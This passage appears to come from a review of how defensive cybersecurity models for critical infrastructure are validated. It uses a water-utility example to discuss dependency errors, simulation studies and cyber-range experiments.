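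A mistake in the dependency graph can do more harm than a mistake in the costs. Suppose the engineers discover that the console K stores the addresses it needs locally and doesn't depend on D. Flooding D then takes down only the portal, for a loss of 1. The defender should now guard K 93% of the time and D only 3%, and the average loss drops to just under 1. Correcting this one dependency changes the plan far more than a fiftyfold change in the cost assigned to water, so an hour spent unplugging the name server in a controlled test may be more useful than a month of refining cost estimates.

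### Exploring policies without a validated model

Many modellers defend unvalidated models as tools for exploration. De Ronde (2018), in *Ecosystem-level simulation of cybersecurity incidents for critical infrastructures*, describes an agent model of attackers, operators and users that can be used to explore the effects of defensive strategies, but would need details from representative infrastructures to design an actual policy. Building such a model can also reveal a hidden dependency before anyone runs it.

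Netkachov, Popov and Salako (2019), in *Quantitative Evaluation of the Efficacy of Defence-in-Depth in Critical Infrastructures*, use models to compare policies because an operator can rarely afford to try more than a few investments for real, while a model can rank many. They simulated a power transmission system with 32 substations and found that they could tune a simple, general model of cyberattacks to give losses similar to those from a detailed model of a specific attack. This suggests that a modeller may not need every detail of an attack. But the result only compares one model with another, and Netkachov and colleagues say the ranking depends on the models being credible.

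Critics object that an unvalidated model makes guesses look more precise than they are. A common reply is that errors cancel when the same model ranks two policies. This is true of errors that affect both policies alike, such as those in the cost of W and the position of the filter, but it may not be true of errors about the attacker. In the nine-hour run, predicting the attacker's order halved the loss, from 92 to 46. But if the attacker skips D, a defender who relies on that prediction loses 61, while one who waits for each failure loses 46. The ranking reverses, so the model supports early filtering only to the extent that its prediction of the attacker is right. A table of losses for several attackers would show this dependence, which decimal places in the losses would hide.

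### Tests with real equipment and people

Bedi and colleagues ran a trial on real firewalls, and Abdallah and colleagues ran an experiment with students. These tests come closest to a real contest, but neither had human attackers facing human defenders who followed a model's recommendations.

The three experts Dobson and Carley consulted agreed that the ideal way to assess a team is on a cyber range, a realistic copy of its network where it can face simulated incidents. Two teams could then play the same scenario. The experts added that most organisations can't afford one. Few have a good substitute either. Of 19 professionals who answered the relevant survey question, only 11 said they usually knew how well their team was performing.

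A cyber range could test the water company's model at fairly low cost for such an exercise. Half of the teams would receive the model's prediction of the attacker's next target, and human attackers would choose their targets freely. If the model predicts average losses of 46 and 92 for the two groups, and losses within each group have a standard deviation of 40, about 12 teams per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each team could take part only once, because it would learn some of what the model is meant to predict about the attackers during the first exercise.
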